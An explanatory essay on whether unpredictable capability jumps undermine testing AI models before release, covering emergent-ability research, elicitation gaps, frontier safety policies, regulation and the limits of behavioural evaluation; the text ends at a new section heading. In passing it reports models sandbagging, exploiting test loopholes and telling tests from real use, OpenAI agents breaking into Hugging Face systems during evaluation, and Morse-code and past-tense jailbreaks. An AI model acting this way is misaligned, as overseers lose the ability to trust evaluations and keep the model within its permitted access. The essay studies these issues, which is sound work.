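# Whether unpredictable capability jumps undermine testing AI models before release

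## What it means to test a model before releasing it, and what can surprise the testers

Under an evaluate-then-deploy strategy, a developer tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities and uses the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

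The strategy applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines them as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because a developer has to take many precautions before anyone knows what the model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, not by writing in its abilities, and find out what else it can do by testing it afterwards.

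### From training run to release decision

A hypothetical company fears that criminals could use its next model to break into hospital computers. It builds twenty practice networks that resemble a hospital's and sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. If the model takes over at least ten networks without human help, the company will sell access only to vetted security firms and filter out requests for attacks. This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment. After training, testers run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. They give the model hacking tools and have it attack the practice networks. It takes over three, so the company releases it to everyone with its ordinary safeguards and plans to repeat the test on the next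 model.

Real policies work the same way, but it is harder to tell from a score whether a model has reached their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership makes the final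 decision.

A model's test result depends on the testers' methods. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) or more computing power. In the invented test, the result might rise from three networks to seven if the testers let the model retry its failed attempts. In a real example from CSET, asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks without further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got out of a model and what someone could get out of it.

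Developers also need measures for comparing one model with the next. One is effective compute, which is training computation (the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP) adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the operations, a training run that uses it counts double. A model's size, measured in parameters (its adjustable numbers), can mislead. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of the company's earlier model Gopher but used similar training computation, and they concluded that no single measure captures scale.

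A second scale, the time horizon, is closer to what a model can do in practice. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The same agents would have a longer horizon at a 50% success rate, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

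### Four premises behind the decision

The invented company inferred from a score of three that it could release its model. The inference is sound only if all of the following are true:

1. The testers drew out what the model can do.
2. The score lies far enough below the threshold.
3. Capability will not cross that distance before the next test.
4. Nothing severe can happen before the test.

Testers can establish that a model has an ability by watching it succeed. They learn much less from a failure, because another prompt or tool might have worked, and CSET concludes that evaluations can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. The problem has been getting worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to mean a model's ability and tendency to perform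 very differently under evaluation than under real conditions. It plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to use a conservative upper bound on the score the model would have reached without it.

A model's safety margin is the distance between its measured capability and the level considered dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic found this distance hard to judge in practice, and describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with human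 participants could provide stronger evidence, but they take so long that more capable models are available by the time the results come in. Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, and OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 while its models were still approaching its High threshold for biology.

A test score describes a model on the day it was tested, with the tools available then. If a company relies on that score for months before testing again, it has to forecast how fast capability will rise and what users might add to the model in the meantime.

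The last premise is easy to overlook because the test comes before the release. But the model may already run code during training and during the test itself, and the company's own engineers may be using it, a practice known as internal deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives two reasons for the company's concern about risks during development. The first is that OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The second is early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

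### How capabilities surprise testers

A capability surprise is a capability that the developer or evaluator did not expect or did not detect at the time of the relevant decision. The source of the surprise determines which premise fails.

Suppose the invented company's next model takes over fifteen practice networks where its predecessor took over three. This jump between model generations falsifies the forecast that capability would stay below the threshold until the next test. The consequences may still be mild. If the company tests the new model before anyone uses it and has the stricter safeguards ready, the testers catch the jump and the if-then commitment works as intended. The jump does real damage if the engineers have already been running the model inside the company for two months, or if the filter will take half a year to build. In the first case, the premise that nothing severe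 can happen before the test is also false.

A model can also have an ability during the test that the testers fail to elicit. For example, three weeks after the release, an outsider with better tools might get the same model to take over twelve networks. The testers' assumption that they had drawn out what the model could do would then have been false when the release decision was made, and every comparison with the threshold would have relied on an underestimate of its abilities.

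Even when testers measure a model's capability correctly, someone may improve the model afterwards. A post-training enhancement is an improvement made after a model's main training, such as better tools, prompting or fine-tuning. If it comes after the test, it can push capability past a threshold that testers forecast the model would not reach, without a new training run to alert anyone. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information emerges about a released model's capabilities.

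Whether an ability counts as missed by the testers or as a later improvement depends partly on when the technique behind it became known. Testers who left out step-by-step prompting made a mistake if it was common knowledge at the time. If it was invented after the test, reasonable diligence would not have helped them, and only a wider safety margin or a repeat of the test could have.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

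The worry about jumps comes largely from 2022 research on language models. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This was striking because a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training computation grows, over more than seven orders of magnitude. On a set of short arithmetic problems, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation and then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models did so only at about 10^23. Developers have also misread such failures. When shown a single example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the model's design.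 Google's PaLM later managed the task with roughly eight times the computation and without the redesign they had proposed.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p. If a point requires all five digits, the expected score is about p^5, if we simplify by treating errors as independent. As p climbs from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues collected the GPT-3 family's answers to two kinds of arithmetic problem and scored the same answers both ways. The jump appeared under all-or-nothing scoring but not under partial credit. With more test questions, even the small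 models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The paper does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities, though Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, an AI institute at his university, that the finding could perhaps put one concern about larger models to rest.

The argument has continued since. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they thought this an incomplete explanation. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected to one of the smooth measures, the Brier score, because it can improve even when a model has learned nothing about which option is correct. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language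 Models*, review later evidence for and against sudden jumps. Sun and Wang examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting point, and found that near a critical size the runs split into clear failures and clear successes. The share of successes rose smoothly with size, but a company that trains its largest model once sees only a single run and may well see a jump. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested.

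CSET makes two observations that matter more to testers than whether a jump is called "emergent". First, an attack that almost works is of little use to an attacker, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. Second, researchers devised the measures that show smooth improvement after they had seen the jumps, so it is unclear whether anyone could have used those measures to predict them.

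### Four positions

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what they imply for testing models before release. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so governments should set and enforce standards for testing, release and monitoring. Sceptics of testing argue that a low score can never show that a model is safe, because someone else may find a capability the testers missed. Those who trust the trends reply that capabilities rise smoothly enough for a developer who measures them regularly to see a threshold coming. Others argue that testing before release comes too late, because a model can do severe harm while its developer is still training, testing or using it internally.

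## The case that unexpected capabilities call for regulation

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic laid out the factual part of this case in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They wrote that developers know roughly how much better a larger model will be overall, which gives them a reason to build it. But developers don't know which particular things the model will be able to do, so they struggle to foresee what will happen when they release it. A year later, a group drawn from AI companies, universities and think tanks used a similar argument to call for new law.

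### From smooth scaling to early regulation

Developers can forecast a model's average error in predicting text. When they increase the model's size, training data and training computation in the right proportions, the error falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Models with lower error also tend to do better on average across many practical tasks. A company can therefore estimate what an improvement will cost and compare that with the revenue it expects. Ganguli and colleagues think this makes a large training run a safer investment than many speculative research projects.

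Individual abilities can improve abruptly as models grow. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare overall performance and individual abilities to weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than any single day.

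The addition result is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than it looks. It relies on the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues later criticised. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters is also more than thirteenfold, so a gradual rise between those sizes would not have shown up. Ganguli and colleagues had only an impression from experience that such jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

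But a model's abilities and biases can also surprise people because nobody has tested for them. Ganguli and colleagues showed this by having language models predict whether a defendant would reoffend, a task they believe such models should not perform. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county and compared their models with COMPAS, an algorithm that produces risk scores for defendants. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false-positive rate for Black defendants was 2.21 times its rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

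Many more people prompt a model after its release than before. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things the model can do. Users have found prompts that greatly improve a model's answers, and developers have connected models to calculators, search engines and other programs.

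By that time many people may have the model or another like it. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in several countries, including China, Israel and South Korea, announced models of similar size. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on several websites. Running a model also costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

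Anderljung and colleagues conclude that governments should act before anyone sees severe harm. A later rule cannot remove copies of a model that are already circulating. Companies also have commercial reasons to release a model, while other people may bear much of the damage. Earlier, Ganguli and colleagues had more tentatively suggested exploring voluntary best practices, which governments could later turn into standards and legislation.

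Even predictable dangers could justify regulation. If everyone knew that next year's models would help people make a particular toxin, a government could require firms that sell the toxin's ingredients to check their customers. Unpredictability adds a reason to regulate the model itself, across all its uses, before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

### How unexpected capabilities worsen the other problems

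Anderljung and colleagues call this difficulty the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. This problem makes two others worse. The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm. Users get around a model's refusals with carefully worded prompts, and the same request for persuasive copy can be harmless or harmful depending on whether it comes from a company or a propagandist. The Proliferation Problem is that models spread quickly through publication, imitation and theft.

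Unexpected abilities make safeguards harder to design because adequate safeguards would have to work against abilities the developer doesn't know about. Suppose a company builds a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks, but its model can also help someone design a poison, an ability nobody has tested for. The filter will let requests for help with poisons through.

It also hides the risk of letting a model spread. If the same company publishes its model's weights because the hacking score was low, and an outsider then gets a much higher score from the model, the company learns too late that it should have kept the weights secure, because it can't take the copies back. The risk is lower when people can use a model only through the company's servers, because the company can restrict or withdraw access. The argument is therefore strongest for models with published weights and models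 that someone might steal.

Some AI models' abilities take longer to copy than others. Researchers took about two years to reproduce and publish the abilities of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A Stanford team spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT within about three months, but Anderljung and colleagues note that later research suggests models made this way don't match the larger model's abilities.

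Unexpected abilities also weaken the case for regulating AI only by sector. A regulator can easily find the hospitals and banks that use a model, but not a criminal who has discovered a new use for a general-purpose chatbot.

### The proposed rules

If nobody can tell in advance which models will be dangerous, someone has to check each one. Anderljung and colleagues propose standards under which developers test for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training, have outside experts examine the model, and decide how to release it based on the assessed risk. For frontier models, they add stricter practices, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. In 2023 the field had no comprehensive set of tests, so they wanted governments to fund research and help build an auditing industry. The standards could become legal requirements over time.

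Regulators also need to know what companies are building. They could learn this from voluntary or compulsory disclosure, audits, and legally protected whistleblowers. All of these can work even if nobody correctly predicts what the next model will do.

Anderljung and colleagues doubt that companies will follow the standards closely enough without government pressure. A supervisory authority could demand information, publish the names of companies that break the rules, and fine them. Because such penalties come after a breach, the paper also considers licences, which a company would need in advance. A licence to release a model would resemble approval of a new drug. Requiring one for development would be less usual, though experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone tests them. The argument for licensing development is that thieves can steal a model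 before its release and that the company may already be using it internally.

Even so, the paper reserves licensing for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It treats licensing as potentially excessive for the models of 2023. The requirement for evidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because if dangerous abilities arrive without warning, the evidence that would justify licensing a model may not appear until the model already exists.

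Regulation also has drawbacks. Anderljung and colleagues list slower innovation, more power for established companies, rules that favour the industry, and governments that abuse their new authority. Some of Anderljung's co-authors worked at companies that such rules would cover, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, attributed the proposal to both genuine safety concerns and business interests, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

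### The reasoning in official texts

Governments expressed concern about unpredictability at a November 2023 summit of 28 countries in Britain, according to CFG's *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) attributed the risks of frontier AI partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A separate UK government paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, added that these capabilities might be greater than the government had been able to assess and had appeared faster than it expected. The declaration encourages developers to test their models and be open about their plans, but it creates no legal duties.

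The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains, a model qualifies under Article 51 if evaluations show that it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act can also cover models with unexpected capabilities, because the Commission can designate a model below this threshold and must update the criteria as the technology changes. A voluntary Code of Practice guides companies in complying with the Act and covers safety margins, the timing of tests and capability forecasts.

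The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new order asking developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026), the administration changed course after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. So the government acted after the ability had appeared, while those who favor regulation because capabilities are unpredictable want it to act beforehand.

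The order covers models based on their cybersecurity ability. Federal agencies develop a secret benchmark, and the director of the US National Security Agency makes the final decision about which models are covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licences, although Mondaq expects that companies may find it hard to refuse. OpenAI agreed to take part within days, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September. Outsiders therefore could not judge how the reviewers would deal with abilities that the benchmark misses. *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* (Infosecurity Magazine)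 suggests that the scheme's force would depend on whether Congress later ties the review to government purchasing or export rules.

Three states have passed binding laws for the most powerful models: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties closely match the visibility Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to have. They would be useful whether capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually, so a legislature could support them without taking a side in the dispute over emergent abilities.

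The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but as of December 2026 Congress had not passed a law that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as attempts. In July 2026 two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the two sponsors released an outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand.

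Unpredictability has also become an argument against overriding state AI rules. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a provision in proposed federal legislation that would override those rules for three years. He warned that state legislatures might be unable to deal with dangers that emerge as AI develops. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

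### Required tests may miss the same abilities

If nobody can foresee what a model will be able to do, the people writing a compulsory test won't know what to include. Anderljung and colleagues accept that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that testing them all is nearly impossible. They also warn that shallow audits can give people a false sense of safety. A legal requirement could do harm by making a pass look more reassuring than it is.

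They propose rules that allow for missed abilities. They add a category for models whose tests found no severe risk but left considerable uncertainty, between the models that pose no severe risk and those in which testers have found one. Their example is an assistant that can read and summarise biology papers as well as a person but cannot produce new insights. Its developer would keep the weights away from high-risk parties and watch for post-training enhancements that make the model more dangerous. It would repeat a shorter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. It would also keep the ability to withdraw the model at short notice, which may mean not publishing the weights. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the developer could treat the model as safe.

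This is a good answer for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it has two problems. If capabilities are as hard to predict as the argument assumes, most new frontier models belong in the uncertain category at release, so the category does little to help a regulator set priorities. A year without surprises is also limited evidence of safety, since someone may invent a better technique soon afterward.

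Required tests can still catch a jump in an ability they measure, so they remain useful despite the objection. Incident reports and whistleblower protections can also expose abilities the testers missed. The objection is therefore strongest against a scheme that relies on one round of tests before release. It applies more to the American review, which has a short window and a benchmark for a single field, than to the three state laws.

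### Training compute as a legal trigger

A law on frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are trained. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold. The revoked order of 2023 and the proposed FRONTIER Act use the same figure, and the AI Act's presumption starts at a tenth of that. Such a threshold is practical because developers plan their training computation carefully, so they know in advance whether the law will cover them. A 10^26 FLOP training run cost roughly $100 million or more in computation alone at 2023 prices, so a company that crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply.

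The case for regulation rests on the claim that nobody can predict dangerous abilities. This trigger is consistent with that claim if computation indicates only how capable a model is likely to be overall, rather than whether it will be dangerous. A regulator can then use computation to choose which models to examine, without claiming to know what the examination will find.

Caputo disputes the assumption about overall capability. He argues that nearly every major rule on frontier AI relies on the belief that pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text, is the main source of progress. By January 2025, companies were also getting gains from "reasoning" models, which use more computation to answer each question. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, and then lets it work on each problem a hundred times longer. The model may solve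 problems it could not solve before, but its training total stays the same. Caputo doubts that the Act's phrase about cumulative training computation can be read to cover such gains.

Caputo also cited reports that the latest large pretraining runs had disappointed their developers, while acknowledging that others disagreed. His objection doesn't depend on those reports, because a trigger based on training becomes less accurate as soon as there is another important route to capability, even if pretraining continues to help. Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, which supports his objection.

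Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated a related weakness in fixed thresholds, which miss more of the models that matter each year because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as newer models do better on standard tests. They also saw that someone could further train a published model that fell just below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more such cases, but it would also cover more harmless models and smaller developers.

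Evaluations or a Commission decision can also bring a model under the AI Act's stricter rules, whatever its training computation. Caputo thinks this safeguard will help less than it appears to. The EU's AI Office has limited resources and cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so it will concentrate on a few leading companies and on models above the compute threshold. If more companies learn to build highly capable models by other means, the office may not know which models to evaluate. He recommends more transparency, closer monitoring of data, algorithms and the computation used to generate answers, and regulators with more expertise.

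A law could instead define its scope by capability, as the American order does. It would then cover a small model that is very good at hacking. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the testing requirement applies to it, and under a voluntary scheme the developer first has to hand the model over. A cybersecurity benchmark would also miss a model whose unexpected ability is in biology.

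Training computation is therefore still a reasonable way to decide which developers must report and test, because it is easy to measure and known in advance. But regulators can't assume that models below the threshold are harmless, so they need the power to extend the rules to them when tests or incidents reveal an unexpected ability. The European Commission has that power in principle, though Caputo questions whether it will have the staff to use it in time.

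## The case that tests cannot show a model to be safe

Anderljung and colleagues respond to unpredictable capabilities by calling for more testing, backed by law. Others agree that capabilities are unpredictable but doubt that more testing will help, and want developers to find a different basis for calling a model safe. Barnett and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out this view in detail in *Declare and Justify* (2024) and a follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

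### Why a failed task proves less than a completed one

*AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses lying as an example. Suppose testers want to show that a model is incapable of lying, and put it through 100 situations designed to make it lie. A single lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but if it never lies, the testers know only that it didn't lie in those 100 situations.

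If the test situations are a random sample of those the model will meet in use, testers can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often it lies. If the model lies in a share q of situations, the chance of seeing no lies in 100 tests is (1 − q)^100, which is about 5% when q is 3%. So 100 tests without a lie are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 30,000 lies in a million situations. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a lie.

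A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but attackers don't choose their tasks from the test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Safeguards must at least handle what the model has done in testing, but nobody knows how much more they should handle. Barnett and Thiergart think this limit applies to any method that judges a model by its observed behaviour, so a larger testing budget wouldn't remove it.

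### What a developer has to assume

*Declare and Justify* argues that a developer who treats a low score as evidence of safety relies on three assumptions. The first is that the testers have thought of every way the model could cause harm. The invented company from the first section tested whether its model could break into hospital networks, but not whether it could talk a nurse into revealing a password.

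The second assumption is that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones. Testers often can't have a model attempt the harmful act itself, so they use a safer task that resembles part of it. A model's failure is reassuring only if the harmful task requires the ability to do the substitute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A low score in one area therefore can't rule out danger in another.

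The third assumption is that testers have elicited something close to the model's best performance. Researchers have measured large gaps between the performance testers elicit and what models can do, and testers have no accepted method for knowing when they have reached a model's limit. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task may also learn the missing skills from instructions and examples in its prompt.

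How thoroughly testers must draw out a model's abilities depends on the threat. To assess misuse, they need to get only as much out of the model as an attacker could. They have an advantage if they fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and they may not match the skill of a hostile state. To assess whether a model will cause harm on its own initiative, testers have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, because such a model might use methods that no human has considered or fail the test on purpose.

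Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, though they think current tests fall well short. They see no way to justify them for models that act on their own, so their argument there is about the limits of behavioural tests in general, not just current ones.

Developers also use today's tests to decide whether it is safe to train a more capable model. They look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This requires seven assumptions:

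1. Testers have foreseen how future models could cause harm.
2. The test tasks measure the precursors well.
3. No model can gain the dangerous ability without the precursors.
4. Testers have elicited the precursors adequately.
5. Enough training computation separates the precursors from the dangerous ability for a test to take place in between.
6. Developers track everything that raises capability, including data and algorithms.
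7. Their forecasts from this information are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart consider the sixth assumption feasible if developers have to report honestly. The third and fifth are harder to defend. A model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but researchers have no good general method for showing that one ability must come before another. The precursor and the dangerous ability could also share a cause and appear at the same time. A good forecasting record would support the seventh assumption, but developers may build only a few more generations of models before one is dangerous, which would leave little time to build that record.

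They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, with a justification for each, and have independent experts review them. Development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold with very high probability. Developers would still run tests, but they couldn't cite a low score as proof of safety unless their assumptions were adequately justified.

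The proposal could do much more than require disclosure. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions. A regulator who agreed and applied the rule strictly would have to halt the development of high-risk models immediately.

### How much support the argument has

The Centre for Future Generations calls policies such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* "not a sufficient solution" because they rely on testing for specific capabilities. The UK's AI Safety Institute has refused to certify models since it began. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Government, 2023), stated that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe" and might not find the limits of a model's capabilities. A year later, in *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the tests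 were not "government safety certificates".

This supports Barnett and Thiergart's factual claims more than their remedy. The institute isn't a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so it might avoid certifying models even if its tests were much better. It has also called the science "too nascent" for certification, which leaves open whether certification will become feasible. In the meantime, it expects testing to provide early warning of some dangers.

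Many researchers share the factual premise of this case. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which summarises research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants, judges that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the system's release.

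Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. They give three reasons for it:

- Many benchmarks, or standard tests, don't measure the ability they claim to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right answer through a shortcut.
- Good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including unsafe medical advice, yet had similar benchmark scores to more reliable models.
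- Testers can't anticipate every failure. Researchers got past some models' safety training simply by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

Some of these problems don't make a dangerous model look safe. A shortcut in a biology test makes the model look more capable than it is, so the developer might impose safeguards the model doesn't need. Training a model on the test questions, a form of manipulation that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* warns about, has the same effect. The study of warm-sounding models concerns reliability, not hidden abilities. The third reason and deliberate underperformance by models, which Bengio and colleagues also discuss, support the case against testing most directly.

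Developers may be able to narrow the gap without predicting every failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes taking real conversations with earlier models, removing identifying details and having the new model write the next reply. Auditors then check the replies for misbehaviour. The developer can publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the rate users later encounter. The method covers situations no tester thought of, because users supplied them. It works least well when the model uses tools, since testers may have to reconstruct the files and websites the model would have used.

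But those users were talking to earlier models. If a new model can suddenly help design a poison, it may attract requests that nobody made before. Even a large sample could miss the one criminal whose request matters most. The method is therefore better suited to common misbehaviour than to rare, severe misuse.

### What could replace a low score

Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative "red lines", which are test results that would halt development until the developer can make a principled case for safety. The lines would be set well below the level that would otherwise cause concern, because a model may be able to do more in the real world than in the test. This approach uses tests for what they do best, which is to prove that a model has an ability. It won't catch abilities that the tests miss, so *Declare and Justify* also calls for a halt when the assumptions lack support. Barnett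 and Thiergart expect developers to face pressure to find a quick fix after a bad result, or to argue that testing is too immature to justify stopping.

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees from developers before development begins. This is much stricter than the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, who would allow the release of models whose risks are uncertain, with monitoring and repeated assessments.

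A developer could try to meet this burden with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a very capable model. Barnett and Thiergart write that they "do not have an adequate answer" to what should replace reliance on tests, and they offer audits, stronger cybersecurity, monitoring and research as partial improvements. A halt that lasts until someone has the answer could therefore go on indefinitely. Someone who expects a catastrophe otherwise may accept this, but if the danger turned out to be small, the halt would sacrifice a great deal for little added safety.

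Developers could also try to build systems whose safety doesn't depend on what they are unable to do. Song and colleagues include research on systems guaranteed to meet a specification, a precise definition of the desired behaviour. A developer could then offer a proof about the system's behaviour instead of a list of tests it failed. Current models are far from this, and Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Even with a proof, a system could meet its specification and still be dangerous if the specification's writers overlooked a way to cause harm.

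The Centre for Future Generations also suggests legal liability, controls on computing hardware, and secure research facilities under international supervision. These measures could reduce risk regardless of test results, so governments could add them to a testing regime without first settling whether testing works.

### Ruling out danger by failed prerequisites

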